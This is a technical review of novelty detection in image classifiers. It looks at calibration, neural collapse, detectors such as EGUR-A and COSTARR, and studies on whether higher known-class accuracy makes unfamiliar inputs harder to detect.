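### Why calibration does not help

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. In symbols, P(predicted class = true class | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. For example, 90% of the recordings that a calibrated classifier labels with 90% confidence are labeled correctly. Developers check this on known classes, so a classifier can pass the check and still assign any level of confidence to its labels for new kinds of input.

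Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 recordings of listed species with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. In use, it also receives 500 recordings of unlisted species and labels them as listed species with the same confidence. Only 900 of the 1,500 labels are then right, or 60%, although accuracy on the listed species is still 90%. If the classifier had given the 500 recordings of unlisted species 40% confidence, its calibration on the listed species would have been the same.

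The most common repair, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a number T that the developer fits on known classes. With T = 2, the two photographs from the start of this section both drop from 99.7% to 92.6%, so confidence still doesn't distinguish them. When there are only two classes, temperature scaling never changes the order of the confidences, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain why more accurate classifiers might detect novelty better, but that argument also requires novel inputs to get low confidence.

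Some systems estimate the probability that an input is "unknown" directly. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) notes that these estimates are often miscalibrated too, and proposes rescaling them with the Good–Turing method, which estimates how often new classes will appear from the share of training examples that are the only one of their class. If 30 of 10,000 recordings are the only recording of their species, about 0.3% of future recordings should be of species not yet seen. Rescaling corrects the average probability of "unknown" but keeps the inputs in the same order, so it doesn't make novel ones easier to pick out. The method also needs training data sampled in the same way as future inputs. If developers had collected hundreds of recordings for each species on a fixed list, the estimate would be zero even if future recordings included other species.

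### Novel inputs close to a known class

A ring ouzel is close to the training data. Its features may lie among those of blackbirds, where high confidence is justified, so even a system with no open space risk could accept it as known. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) attributes overconfidence on such inputs to this overlap between known and unknown classes.

Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, propose a measure for these cases. It is the share of novel inputs that the system accepts, counting only those to which the underlying classifier gives a confidence of at least 0.9:

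high-confidence false acceptance = (novel inputs with confidence ≥ 0.9 that the system accepts) / (novel inputs with confidence ≥ 0.9).

A simple linear classifier was trained on 100 bird species and tested with 100 others, using features from DINOv2, a large image encoder that learned from unlabeled pictures. With a softmax threshold, the system accepted 16.3% of all photographs of the new species as known, but 44.2% of the high-confidence ones.

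These figures differ because they express the same errors as shares of different totals. The threshold must have been above 0.9, since otherwise the system would have accepted every high-confidence input. All the photographs it accepted therefore belong to the high-confidence group. Out of 1,000 novel photographs, it accepted 163, which is 0.442 of the roughly 369 in that group. The more informative result is that more than a third of the photographs of unlisted species got a listed name with at least 90% confidence. The ReLU theorem does not explain this result, because DINOv2 uses layer normalisation.

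Chen and colleagues also argue that better encoders can make the problem worse. On photographs of aircraft, high-confidence false acceptance rose from 0.484 to 0.869 when they replaced an older network, ResNet50, with DINOv2. This comparison is weak support for the claim that a more capable classifier is less sensitive to novelty. The ResNet50 system accepted and correctly labelled only 10% of the known aircraft, against 49.5% with DINOv2, so it may have accepted fewer novel aircraft only because it accepted fewer inputs of any kind.

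The two systems' thresholds were not matched either. When Chen and colleagues made the DINOv2 threshold stricter for another test, its high-confidence false acceptance fell to 0.326. It still accepted and correctly labelled 29.5% of known aircraft, so at that setting it did better than ResNet50 on both measures. The comparison is imperfect, though, because each encoder's own confidence determines which images are in its high-confidence group. If ResNet50 was rarely 90% confident, its 0.484 could be based on only a handful of images. The results show that a stronger encoder can still make confident errors, but not that it makes more of them.

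### Checking the evidence for the proposed class

After the classifier predicts a class, Chen and colleagues' method, EGUR-A, runs four checks on the features to test whether the input resembles that class's training examples. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate these checks on a ring ouzel that the classifier has labelled a blackbird.

| Check | What it measures | Ring ouzel | Limit | Strength |
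|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Distance to the nearest training blackbirds | 0.9 | at most 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Uniqueness | That distance divided by the distance to the nearest other class | 0.75 | at most 0.9 | 0.17 |
| Local consistency | Share of the nearest training photographs that show blackbirds | 0.8 | at least 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Prototype advantage | How much closer the average blackbird is than the next class's average, as a share of the latter distance | 0.33 | at least 0.05 | 0.28 |

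Each check has a strength from 0 to 1 that measures how comfortably the input passes it. EGUR-A subtracts the lowest strength from 1 to get the local risk, which is 0.9 here. Because it uses the lowest value, a good result on one check cannot make up for a bad result on another.

EGUR-A also calculates a residual risk. It finds the directions in which the features of known training images mostly vary, and measures how much of the new input's features lies outside them. The final risk is α × local risk + (1 − α) × residual risk, and EGUR-A accepts the input if this risk is below a threshold. With α = 0.8 and a residual risk of 0.3, the ring ouzel's risk is 0.78.

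The table below compares EGUR-A with a softmax threshold and with ViM, an earlier detector that also uses a residual. Chen and colleagues set all three to reject the same share of known inputs. The third dataset has 500 known classes of everyday objects and animals, and its novel images come from similar classes.

| Dataset | Known inputs rejected | Softmax | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 0.261 | 0.246 | 0.198 |
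| Aircraft | 70% | 0.326 | 0.097 | 0.071 |
| Objects and animals | 24% | 0.847 | 0.360 | 0.336 |

EGUR-A has the lowest rate of high-confidence false acceptance on all three, but it also rejects many known inputs. A survey using it would discard 41% of its listed birds, far more than the 5% that researchers usually allow. On aircraft, the system accepted and correctly labelled only 27% of known inputs.

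The measure also favours EGUR-A over softmax because it counts only high-confidence errors. At these strict settings on the bird photographs, a softmax threshold can accept only high-confidence inputs, so all its errors count. Out of 1,000 novel birds, softmax accepts 97. EGUR-A accepts 116, but only about 73 of them with high confidence. EGUR-A is therefore better if people review low-confidence labels and trust the rest, but slightly worse otherwise. Other measures also give mixed results. EGUR-A's AUROC on birds is 80.6%, below softmax's 85.2%, but when each system accepts 95% of known birds, EGUR-A wrongly accepts 49% of novel ones and softmax 82%.

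The four checks seem to matter mainly for the birds. Using the residual alone gave 0.338 there, much worse than EGUR-A's 0.198, but it matched or slightly beat EGUR-A on aircraft (0.070) and the third dataset (0.323). EGUR-A sets α from known data. The value was 0.8 for birds, 0.6 for aircraft and 0.2 for the third dataset, so the four checks had little influence on the third. The rule for setting α includes a fixed adjustment that Chen and colleagues justify by its effect on novel aircraft, so the design was not wholly independent of the test. However, the same rule picked the best of five weights on a held-out dataset of cars.

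EGUR-A leaves the encoder unchanged, so it can use only the differences that the features preserve. If the encoder gives a ring ouzel the same features as a typical blackbird, the ring ouzel passes all four checks, and its residual is no larger than a blackbird's.

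## What training on known classes makes a network ignore

The overfitting explanation assumes that training removes from the features many of the differences that would reveal a new class. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, estimates that a network needs only about log₂ k bits of information to choose one of k classes. Nine yes-or-no answers are therefore enough to pick one of the Finnish classifier's 263 species, and training does not reward the network for keeping more information than that.

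### Directions in which known classes do not differ

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, prove a version of this for linear classifiers, which compute each logit directly from the input. They assume that the inputs of each known class i form a round (Gaussian) cloud about a centre μ_i. The semantic difference space S contains the directions in which these centres differ:

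S = span{μ_1 − μ_2, …, μ_(k−1) − μ_k}.

The covariate space consists of all directions at right angles to S. By the theorem, a trained classifier's output does not depend on an input's position in the covariate space. If the centre of a new class differs from that of a known class only in those directions, the classifier's outputs for the two classes have the same distribution, however far apart the centres are.

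The proof concerns how a single weight changes during training. In a covariate direction, the average input is the same for every known class, so a weight there doesn't help separate them. Training also includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and each step multiplies the weight's size by at most √(1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. The weight therefore shrinks towards zero. The proof also assumes that the classifier's average probability for each of the k known classes stays at 1/k during training, and that a class's probability tends to rise with any input variable that has a positive weight for it.

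Long and colleagues illustrate the theorem with four known classes in four dimensions. Their centres are (2, 2, 2, 2), (2, −2, 2, 2), (−2, 2, 2, 2) and (−2, −2, 2, 2), so they differ only in the first two coordinates. Long and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples of each class, then tested whether three detectors, including softmax confidence and the energy score, could tell class 1 from various new classes.

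| Centre of the new class | Distance from the centre of class 1 | AUROC of the three detectors |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0 | 50–52% |
| (2, 2, −2, 2) | 4.0 | 50–51% |
| (2, 2, −2, −2) | 5.7 | 50–51% |
| (0, 2, 2, 2) | 2.0 | 74–78% |
| (0, 2, −2, 2) | 4.5 | 73–79% |
| (0, 2, −2, −2) | 6.0 | 74–80% |

The new class at (2, 2, −2, −2) is farther from class 1 than the nearest known class is, and a detector that measured the last two coordinates would separate it from class 1 almost perfectly. The trained classifier's output doesn't show this difference. To see why, suppose that its weights are (1, 1, 0, 0) for class 1 and (1, −1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0, 0) for the other classes. The centre of class 1 and the point (2, 2, −2, −2) then both get logits of 4, 0, 0 and −4, which give a confidence of 96%. The point (0, 2, 2, 2) is much closer to class 1, but it gets logits of 2,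 −2, 2 and −2 and a confidence of only 49%.

A new class must differ from the known classes within S to be detected, but that difference is not always enough. The detectable classes in this test lie halfway between two known classes, where confidence is low. With the same simplified weights, a new class centred at (6, 2, 2, 2) would get 98% confidence at its centre, more than class 1 itself gets.

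With k known classes, S has at most k − 1 dimensions. Adding a class can enlarge S but never shrink it, so the theorem also does not support the stronger claim that learning more distinctions makes a classifier less sensitive. Long and colleagues tested this implication on photographs in an experiment with dog breeds.

For non-linear networks, their result is a limit on sensitivity. If c_j is an input variable that does not affect the correct label, and f is the network's output, then

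|∂f/∂c_j| ≤ 4ε / (p_m P K (b − a)²).

Here ε is an upper limit on the training loss, P is the probability that an input falls within the region under study, p_m is the lowest probability density of c_j there, b − a is the range of c_j in that region, and K is a constant that depends on the loss function. As the loss approaches zero, so does the network's sensitivity to c_j. The proof assumes that the input variables are independent and that the output changes at a constant rate with c_j within the region. Neither assumption is realistic for photographs. Long and colleagues describe the result as a conceptual extension of the linear case.

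The limit is also of little use for features that never occur in training. Lighting varies among photographs of listed birds, so a network can learn to ignore it. But if no listed bird has a white breast band, b − a is close to zero for that variable and the limit is too large to constrain the network, which may or may not respond to the band.

Long and colleagues tested the idea on DomainNet, a collection of images of the same kinds of object in six styles. They trained one network to recognize 300 kinds of object and another to recognize five of the styles, using the same images. They repeated the experiment for three choices of held-out style. The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence.

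| What is new in the test | Network trained on objects | Network trained on styles |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, in known styles | 73–76% | 51–52% |
| Style: quick line drawings | 80% | 95% |
| Style: infographics | 76% | 82% |
| Style: clip art | 53% | 85% |

The network trained on styles did little better than guessing on new objects, as the theory predicts. But the network trained on objects often detected quick drawings, even though style was not part of its task. It correctly named only 14.5% of the objects in those drawings, compared with 61.7% in clip art. The drawings apparently lacked many of the features it used to recognise objects, which lowered its confidence.

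### Missing familiar features

The familiarity hypothesis describes this effect. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) credits the hypothesis to Dietterich and Guyer, who proposed it in 2022. It holds that scores such as the largest logit detect a novel class because familiar features are missing, not because the network has found anything new. For example, a bird classifier would give a photograph of a lorry a low score because the photograph shows no beak or feathers, and the wheels would not affect the score.

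One test of this idea used a network trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. On average, images from the six known classes had about 10 features with values above 1, while images from the other four classes had about 6. An image with fewer strong features usually has a lower largest logit.

A second experiment tested whether the missing features respond to the objects or to the background. The network learned eight kinds of object, including birds, dogs and trains. To find the features that respond to objects, the researchers blurred the object in each photograph, left the background sharp, and noted which features weakened. Then, in 857 photographs of seven new kinds of object, they compared each feature's contribution to the largest logit with its average contribution for the predicted class. In the photograph with the lowest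 score, the object features that count in favour of the predicted class lowered the logit by 6.2, while all the other features they classified lowered it by only 1.3. Across the 857 photographs, these object features accounted for nearly all of the variation in the score.

The hypothesis implies several kinds of failure:

- **A novel object beside a familiar one.** If a ring ouzel and a blackbird are in the same photograph, the blackbird supplies all the familiar features. The largest logit stays high and the system does not notice the ring ouzel. Running an object detector first and scoring each bird separately could help.
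- **A familiar object that is partly hidden.** A blackbird behind leaves shows fewer familiar features, so the system may reject it as unknown. When the researchers blurred the objects in the known photographs, an extreme form of this, AUROC fell from 67% to 54%.
- **Deliberate manipulation.** Enevoldsen and colleagues confirmed that small, calculated changes to the pixels of a novel image can easily raise its largest logit.

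The hypothesis also predicts that a network will detect novelty better if it learns more classes, because its features become more informative. In a test with ten known and ten novel classes, training on 80 additional classes raised AUROC from 76% to 89%, even though the novelty score used only the logits of the ten known classes. This improvement is the opposite of what the stronger claim predicts. However, the additional classes also gave the network about nine times as many training images, so the gain may not come from the extra distinctions alone.

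Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that novel inputs have shorter feature vectors than known ones in some networks and longer ones in others, and that the pattern also varies between classes. Fewer or weaker features are therefore not a universal sign of novelty.

### Features that the last layer suppresses

Rabinowitz and colleagues' attenuation hypothesis explains why logits reveal when familiar features are missing but not when unfamiliar ones are present. A feature that helps identify one class is often irrelevant to another, so training gives it a very small weight for the other class. The feature then hardly affects that class's logit, even when its value is unusual.

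Suppose the toy bird classifier's list also includes the dipper, a river bird with a white breast, and the network has a fourth feature that responds to white on the breast. This feature's weight for "blackbird" is only 0.02. A typical blackbird has feature values of 2.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and a blackbird logit of 5.0. A ring ouzel has the same first three values, but the white band on its breast makes the fourth 3.0, which raises the blackbird logit to 5.06. If the dipper logit is lower, the classifier calls the ring ouzel a blackbird. The white band produces the ring ouzel's largest feature value, but it raises the blackbird logit by about 1% when it should lower it.

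Their detector, COSTARR, uses the features both before and after this weighting. If F is the list of features and W_m the list of weights for the predicted class m, then H = F ⊙ W_m is the list of their products, which the last layer would normally add up. COSTARR joins F and H into one longer list, C, and compares it with the average list for class m, written M:

similarity = ½ (1 + (C · M) / (‖C‖ ‖M‖)).

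The final score is this similarity multiplied by the largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the toy example, the fraction in the formula is 1 for the typical blackbird and 0.87 for the ring ouzel, so their similarities are 1 and 0.93. The ring ouzel's fraction would be 0.57 using F alone and almost exactly 1 using H alone.

The paper illustrates the hypothesis with one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It compares 40 photographs from that class with novel images that the network confidently assigned to it. The mean logit was 8.96 for the known images and 8.14 for the novel ones, which is 9% lower. The mean COSTARR score was 0.647 for the known images and 0.369 for the novel ones, which is 43% lower. This suggests that COSTARR separates the two groups more clearly than the logit does, but the example covers only one class, and the means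 do not show how much the scores overlap.

A broader test used NINCO, a set of novel images that its developers checked for overlap with ImageNet's classes. The table shows the area under the open-set classification rate curve for softmax confidence, COSTARR, and reduced versions of COSTARR that use only the similarity of the products or only the similarity of the features.

| Network | Softmax confidence | Products only (H) | Features only (F) | COSTARR |
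|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.664 | 0.365 | 0.681 | 0.699 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.754 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.782 |
| Hiera-H | 0.760 | 0.807 | 0.809 | 0.812 |

COSTARR does best on all three networks, but the reduced versions only partly support its explanation, the attenuation hypothesis. If small weights hid most of the evidence, the products should do much worse than the features. On the two newer networks, the products do almost as well as the features, and both beat softmax confidence. Most of the gain on those networks seems to come from comparing the whole pattern with the class average instead of adding it up into a single logit. The ResNet-50 results fit the hypothesis better, but the reduced versions also choose the label by similarity, so the low score for the products on that network could partly reflect wrong labels for known images.

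### Lost from the features or left unused?

Garrepalli's oracle analysis measures how much information a network's features contain about whether an input is novel. Garrepalli trains a network on the known classes, freezes it, and trains a second classifier, the oracle, to separate known from novel inputs using only the network's features. The oracle learns from labelled examples of the novel classes, which a real detector would not have. If even the oracle does badly, the features probably lack the information. If it does much better than an ordinary detector, the features contain information that the detector does not use.

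A further test trains the network itself on the novel classes too, then trains an oracle on its features. This estimates how well the same network design could do if no class were unknown. The table gives the AUROC for networks trained with softmax, using the better result where Garrepalli reports two kinds of oracle.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (6 known, 4 novel classes) | CIFAR-100 (80 known, 20 novel classes) |
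|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 77.6% | 71.7% |
| Oracle, network trained on known classes | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| Oracle, network trained on all classes | 98.7% | 82.2% |

On CIFAR-10, about 13 points of AUROC were available in the features but unused, and another 8 were missing because the network had not trained on the novel classes. On CIFAR-100, the figures were about 9 and 2 points. Even the best CIFAR-100 oracle was far from perfect, but specialising in known classes cannot explain this, since its network had trained on all the classes, including the novel ones. Garrepalli's CIFAR-100 networks were also poor classifiers, with closed-set accuracy of about 56%.

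Garrepalli also trained networks to reconstruct the image from the features while classifying it, which forces the features to retain more information. On CIFAR-10, this raised the oracle's AUROC from 90.5% to 98.3%, but raised the largest logit's AUROC only from 77.6% to 78.7%. Retaining more information in the features therefore helps little if the score does not use it.

These figures depend on the oracle. On the same reconstruction features, an oracle that also had to name the known classes reached only 85.1%. An oracle's task is also easier than a real detector's, because it needs to recognise only the novel classes in its training examples.

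Long and colleagues found a similar gap with a simpler oracle, a linear classifier trained on the features of an ImageNet network. On SSB-hard, a difficult set of novel classes, the oracle reached an AUROC of 96.8%, while the best of ten ordinary detectors reached 77.2%. On NINCO, the figures were 93.6% and 85.2%. But the same kind of oracle also separated ordinary ImageNet photographs from artificially corrupted ones with an AUROC of 98.7%, although both showed known classes. A high score can therefore reflect differences in how the images look, even when none of them shows a new class.

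Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran (2026), in *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles*, used an electronic nose, an array of gas sensors, to measure the gases given off by acorns infected with one of five root pathogens. They left out each pathogen in turn and trained a network on the other four and an uninfected control, so their detectors never trained on the novel class. All their classifiers had an accuracy of at least 98.6% on known classes, but softmax confidence detected the missing pathogen with an average AUROC of only 57%. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, computed from five features of the same network, reached 97%. This distance counts a deviation more heavily in directions where known inputs vary little.

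The energy score averaged 38%, so the new odours often produced higher logits than the known ones. Under the familiarity hypothesis, the known odours should produce the higher logits. The network was highly accurate and labelled new odours confidently, which broadly fits the overfitting explanation, but its features still contained the information needed to reject those odours.

Feature distance isn't a general solution. Siwek and colleagues tested a similar network on gas data collected over three years, during which the sensors drifted. The distance scored 63% and softmax confidence scored 68%. Neither experiment had enough novel classes to show a statistically significant difference between the methods. On the CIFAR-10 photographs used to test the familiarity hypothesis, a Mahalanobis distance scored 60%, compared with 88% for the largest logit.

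### Neural collapse

If training continues long after a network labels all its training examples correctly, the features of each class tend to shrink towards a single point. Researchers call this neural collapse. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list four properties:

1. The features of each class concentrate around the class average.
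2. The class averages spread out as evenly as possible around their common centre. With three classes, they point in directions 120 degrees apart.
3. The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
4. The classifier in effect picks the class with the nearest average.

Full collapse needs prolonged training, but *MahaVar* (2026) notes that the same trends appear earlier, in many kinds of network.

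Under neural collapse, all blackbirds have practically the same features, so those features no longer record how one blackbird differs from another. This supports the premise less strongly than it seems to, because the definition of neural collapse covers only inputs from known classes, and detection also depends on where novel inputs end up. Suppose that blackbirds lie 0.5 from their class average and ring ouzels, a novel species, lie 0.8 from it. Ring ouzels become easier to detect if further training reduces these distances to 0.1 and 0.6, but if it reduces both to 0.1, distance no longer separates the two species.

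Harun and colleagues found that layers with stronger collapse were better at detecting new kinds of input. They trained a network on 100 ImageNet classes, then measured how collapsed its layers were and how well each layer detected images from four other datasets. The correlation between collapse and detection was 0.77. They also trained new classifiers on each layer's features, and the correlation between collapse and how well these classifiers learned the classes in the other datasets was −0.60. The more collapsed layers therefore seem to have lost information about new classes, consistent with the premise, yet they were better at detecting that an input was new. Telling new classes apart takes more information than detecting that an input belongs to none of the known classes.

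These correlations compare layers within one network. Later layers usually collapse more, but they also differ from earlier ones in other ways, so collapse may not be what improves detection. The correlations also don't show how detection changes when the same network trains for longer or becomes more accurate.

Other work finds that collapse can be harmful. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that detection got worse with CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls each input's features towards its class average. Its own detector does not use this penalty, but it does rescale all feature vectors to the same length, which, according to the paper, makes collapse happen early. The result is therefore evidence only against forcing the clusters to be tighter, rather than against collapse in general. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that detectors can miss inputs with simple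 geometric structures because collapse concentrates the features in a few directions useful for classification.

Haas and colleagues found that rescaling the features improved detection, but later papers disagree about what the experiment shows. Harun and colleagues cite it as evidence that collapse helps. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) says that collapse-like features were harmful in the experiment and that rescaling partly corrected the problem.

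Some detectors use the collapsed structure directly. *Beyond the Class Subspace* describes one that checks how closely an input's features align with the weights of the predicted class, and also considers the features' length. This works only if the features of novel inputs point in different directions from those of known inputs. *BootOOD* (2025) criticises existing methods for relying on strong assumptions of this kind.

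*Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) extends the theory to unknown classes by treating them as classes with no training examples. The known classes still collapse, but the last layer's weights for the unknown classes undergo "minority collapse", in which the weights for very rare classes become indistinguishable. Adding classes without training examples is therefore not enough for a network to learn to tell new classes apart.

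Harun and colleagues suggest using different layers for different purposes. They add a training term that pushes neighbouring feature vectors apart in the main part of the network, which limits collapse there and keeps the features varied. They also add a block with a fixed, evenly spaced structure that encourages collapse just before the last layer. The network uses the collapsed features to label known classes and detect novel inputs, and can use the more varied features later to learn the new classes.

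## Does higher accuracy on known classes make novelty harder to notice?

Early papers on open-set recognition mostly presented a method as good if it improved novelty detection without reducing accuracy on known classes. In 2021, Vaze and colleagues tested how the two are related.

### Accuracy and detection rise together

Vaze and colleagues first trained a small network on standard benchmarks whose classes are split into known and novel. On the hardest, TinyImageNet, the network learns 20 of 200 classes and the other 180 are novel. They tried ordinary training and two versions of a specialised open-set method, and averaged each result over five splits. Across benchmarks and methods, the correlation between known-class accuracy and AUROC was 0.95, where 1 would mean that every point fell on a rising straight line.

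That correlation overstates the link between accuracy and novelty detection because it pools easy datasets with hard ones. If a dataset's classes look alike, a network tends to be worse at both classifying the known ones and rejecting the new ones. Wang and colleagues later trained another network in the ordinary way and scored novelty with the largest logit. It reached an accuracy of 97.1% and an AUROC of 92.5% on CIFAR-10, but only 83.4% and 81.3% on TinyImageNet. Pooling datasets like these would produce a high correlation even if, on any single dataset, a more accurate network was no better at detecting novelty.

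The second experiment by Vaze and colleagues avoids this problem because every network had to recognise the same 1,000 ImageNet classes and reject the same novel images. The networks came from several families with very different designs. The novel images came from two sets of 1,000 classes each, a hard set whose classes resemble the known ones and an easy set whose classes do not. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy one. Within the ResNet family alone, the correlation was 0.99 on the hard set and 1.00 on the easy one.

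One network did not fit the trend on either set. It was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. However, its developers had pretrained it on a larger collection that included the supposedly novel classes.

Correlations like these do not show that accuracy itself improves detection, but Vaze and colleagues also raised accuracy deliberately. They trained for longer, distorted the training images more heavily, softened the labels (label smoothing) and combined several networks. On TinyImageNet, AUROC rose along with accuracy. With these changes and the largest logit as its score, an ordinary classifier beat the best published open-set methods on four of six benchmarks. When the leading specialised method was given the same improvements, it performed almost the same as the ordinary classifier.

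These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that accurate classifiers have overfitted to their known classes in a way that hides new ones. But they don't isolate the effect of accuracy, because longer training or heavier distortion also changes the features in other ways.

### The calibration argument

Vaze and colleagues explain the trend through calibration, in four steps:

1. The usual training loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Suppose that 70% of photographs with a certain blurred shape show blackbirds and the rest show song thrushes. Predicting 70% gives an average loss of 0.61, while predicting 99% gives 1.39.
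2. With unlimited training data, a network that minimises this loss is therefore perfectly calibrated.
3. If a network's test error indicates how close it is to that ideal, more accurate networks should be better calibrated.
4. If low confidence is then used as a sign of novelty, more accurate networks should be better at detecting it.

The first two steps are mathematics, but the other two are assumptions. The fourth is doubtful because good calibration on known classes does not ensure low confidence on novel inputs. Later evidence also counts against the third. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right, in 56 networks. The original version of their network had an accuracy of 76.2% and a calibration error of 3.6%, while the most accurate version had an accuracy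 of 80.9% and a calibration error of 41%.

Calibration was also a poor guide to detection. Two of the 56 networks had accuracies of just under 80% and calibration errors of 3% and 22%, yet their average AUROCs were 83.5% and 83.1%. Across all 56, the rank correlation between calibration error and AUROC was −0.17. Lower calibration error therefore tended to go with better detection, which fits the argument, but this relationship came almost entirely from the adversarially trained networks, with little or none among the others.

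### Support, and a reported reversal

Two later studies supported the positive trend. According to Krumpl and colleagues, Galil and colleagues (2023) found it across many pretrained networks when they used softmax confidence to detect novelty. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues (2024) found it in a smaller benchmark on label noise (wrong labels in the training data). When they separated the known test inputs that a network classified correctly from those it got wrong, almost all of the correlation came from the correctly classified ones.

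Both studies compared networks of different designs, and the second also varied the training dataset. A larger or better-designed network may be both more accurate and better at detecting novelty without one causing the other. Wrong training labels could likewise damage both abilities.

Later papers sometimes cite Wang and colleagues (2024) for the opposite result. They write that detection is positively related to accuracy on small datasets and inversely related on large ones. But they give no coefficient in that sentence, and the graph discussed next to it plots open-set performance against OOD detection performance, not accuracy. The main large-scale comparison covers three training methods: ordinary training, a specialised open-set method, and Outlier Exposure, which shows the network examples of unfamiliar images during training. These methods differ in so many ways that a trend across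 them in either direction would be weak evidence about the effect of accuracy.

Even for small-scale data, whether the statement holds depends on the test. The table shows results for the largest logit. In the first pair of columns, CIFAR-10 is the known data and the results are averaged over six other image collections. In the second pair, the classes of TinyImageNet are split into known and new.

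| Training method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, other collections | Accuracy, TinyImageNet | AUROC, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 94.4% | 83.4% | 81.3% |
| Specialised open-set | 91.0% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 84.8% |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.2% | 98.6% | 83.4% | 80.2% |

On the CIFAR-10 test, the most accurate network has the lowest AUROC, but on TinyImageNet the most accurate network has the highest. The study usefully compares detectors and benchmarks, but it is weak evidence for a negative correlation between accuracy and novelty detection.

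### One network, 56 training recipes

Krumpl and colleagues kept the design and training data the same across 56 networks. All were ResNet-50s, a widely used image classifier, trained only on ImageNet. Their training recipes differed in such things as how the developers altered the images, what loss they used and how long they trained the networks. None of the recipes was designed to improve novelty detection.

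The 56 fall into six groups:

- the original recipe from 2015, with an accuracy of 76.19%
- adversarial training, in which the training images contain small changes calculated to mislead the network
- recipes that distort or combine the training images
- recipes that first learn features by comparing images, then train the last layer on the labels
- modern recipes that combine many techniques to maximise accuracy
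- one network whose main filters stayed at random values.

Krumpl and colleagues tested each network with 21 post-hoc detectors on eight collections of novel images. Two of the collections contain classes similar to ImageNet's, three contain photographs that differ more from ImageNet's, and two contain handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. The last contains artificial images, some of which imitate faults such as a broken camera sensor.

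Novelty detection first improved as accuracy rose, then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to the accuracy of the original recipe, −0.082 beyond it, and 0.04 over the whole range.

The rising part consists mostly of adversarially trained networks. In one series, the permitted changes to the images grew step by step while the rest of the training stayed the same. Accuracy fell from 76% to 56%, and average AUROC from 89% to 74%. The less accurate networks were also less sensitive to novelty, which is further evidence against the claim. But adversarial training impairs networks in an unusual way, so the series does not show what happens when a developer improves an ordinary classifier.

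The decline after the original recipe is very small. Squaring −0.082 gives 0.007, so accuracy accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the AUROC ranks. The decline is statistically significant only because the calculation includes a very large number of combinations of network, detector and test. Summarising the study in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) also describe AUROC as falling "slightly", and link this to recipes with strong regularisation. Regularisation techniques stop a network from fitting its training data too closely.

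Some networks differ greatly from one another despite the small coefficient. The table gives each network's average AUROC over all detectors and tests. AugMix blends several distorted copies of the same photograph. Mixup blends photographs of different things, and CutMix pastes part of one photograph into another. The A1h, A2 and A3 recipes come from timm, a library of image classifiers, and TorchVision 2 is the modern recipe from another library.

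| Recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| timm A3 | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| timm A2 | 79.9% | 86.7% |
| timm A1h | 80.2% | 75.7% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% |

The most accurate network has the lowest AUROC in the table, as we would expect if higher accuracy made novelty harder to notice. The nine networks with accuracies above 79% have an average AUROC of about 82%, and none of them reached 87%, although many less accurate networks did. Yet three recipes with accuracies of about 77.5% differ by more than ten points of AUROC, and so do two recipes at about 80%. If accuracy itself made novelty harder to detect, networks with similar accuracy should detect it about equally well, so something else in the recipes must account for most of the difference.

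The study covers only one network design in detail. A smaller check on four vision transformers, all trained only on ImageNet, gave a similar result. They were more accurate than the ResNet-50s but no better at detecting novelty. This fits the earlier comparison with the DINOv2 encoder, which also gave no clear sign that a stronger network makes novelty harder to notice.

### Detectors that suit one recipe

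The 21 detectors also behaved differently from one another, which averages don't show. Softmax confidence improved steeply as accuracy rose towards that of the original recipe, while a detector based on the distance to the nearest training images improved only modestly. Above that accuracy, the detectors SCALE and ReAct got much worse, others hardly changed, and one did not decline at all.

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its possible sources:

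| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Type of novel image | 34.2% |
| Pairing of recipe and detector | 21.1% |
| Recipe alone | 9.7% |
| Combination of recipe, detector and type of image | 8.7% |
| Detector alone | 7.1% |
| Pairing of detector and type of image | 5.3% |
| Pairing of recipe and type of image | 3.4% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% |

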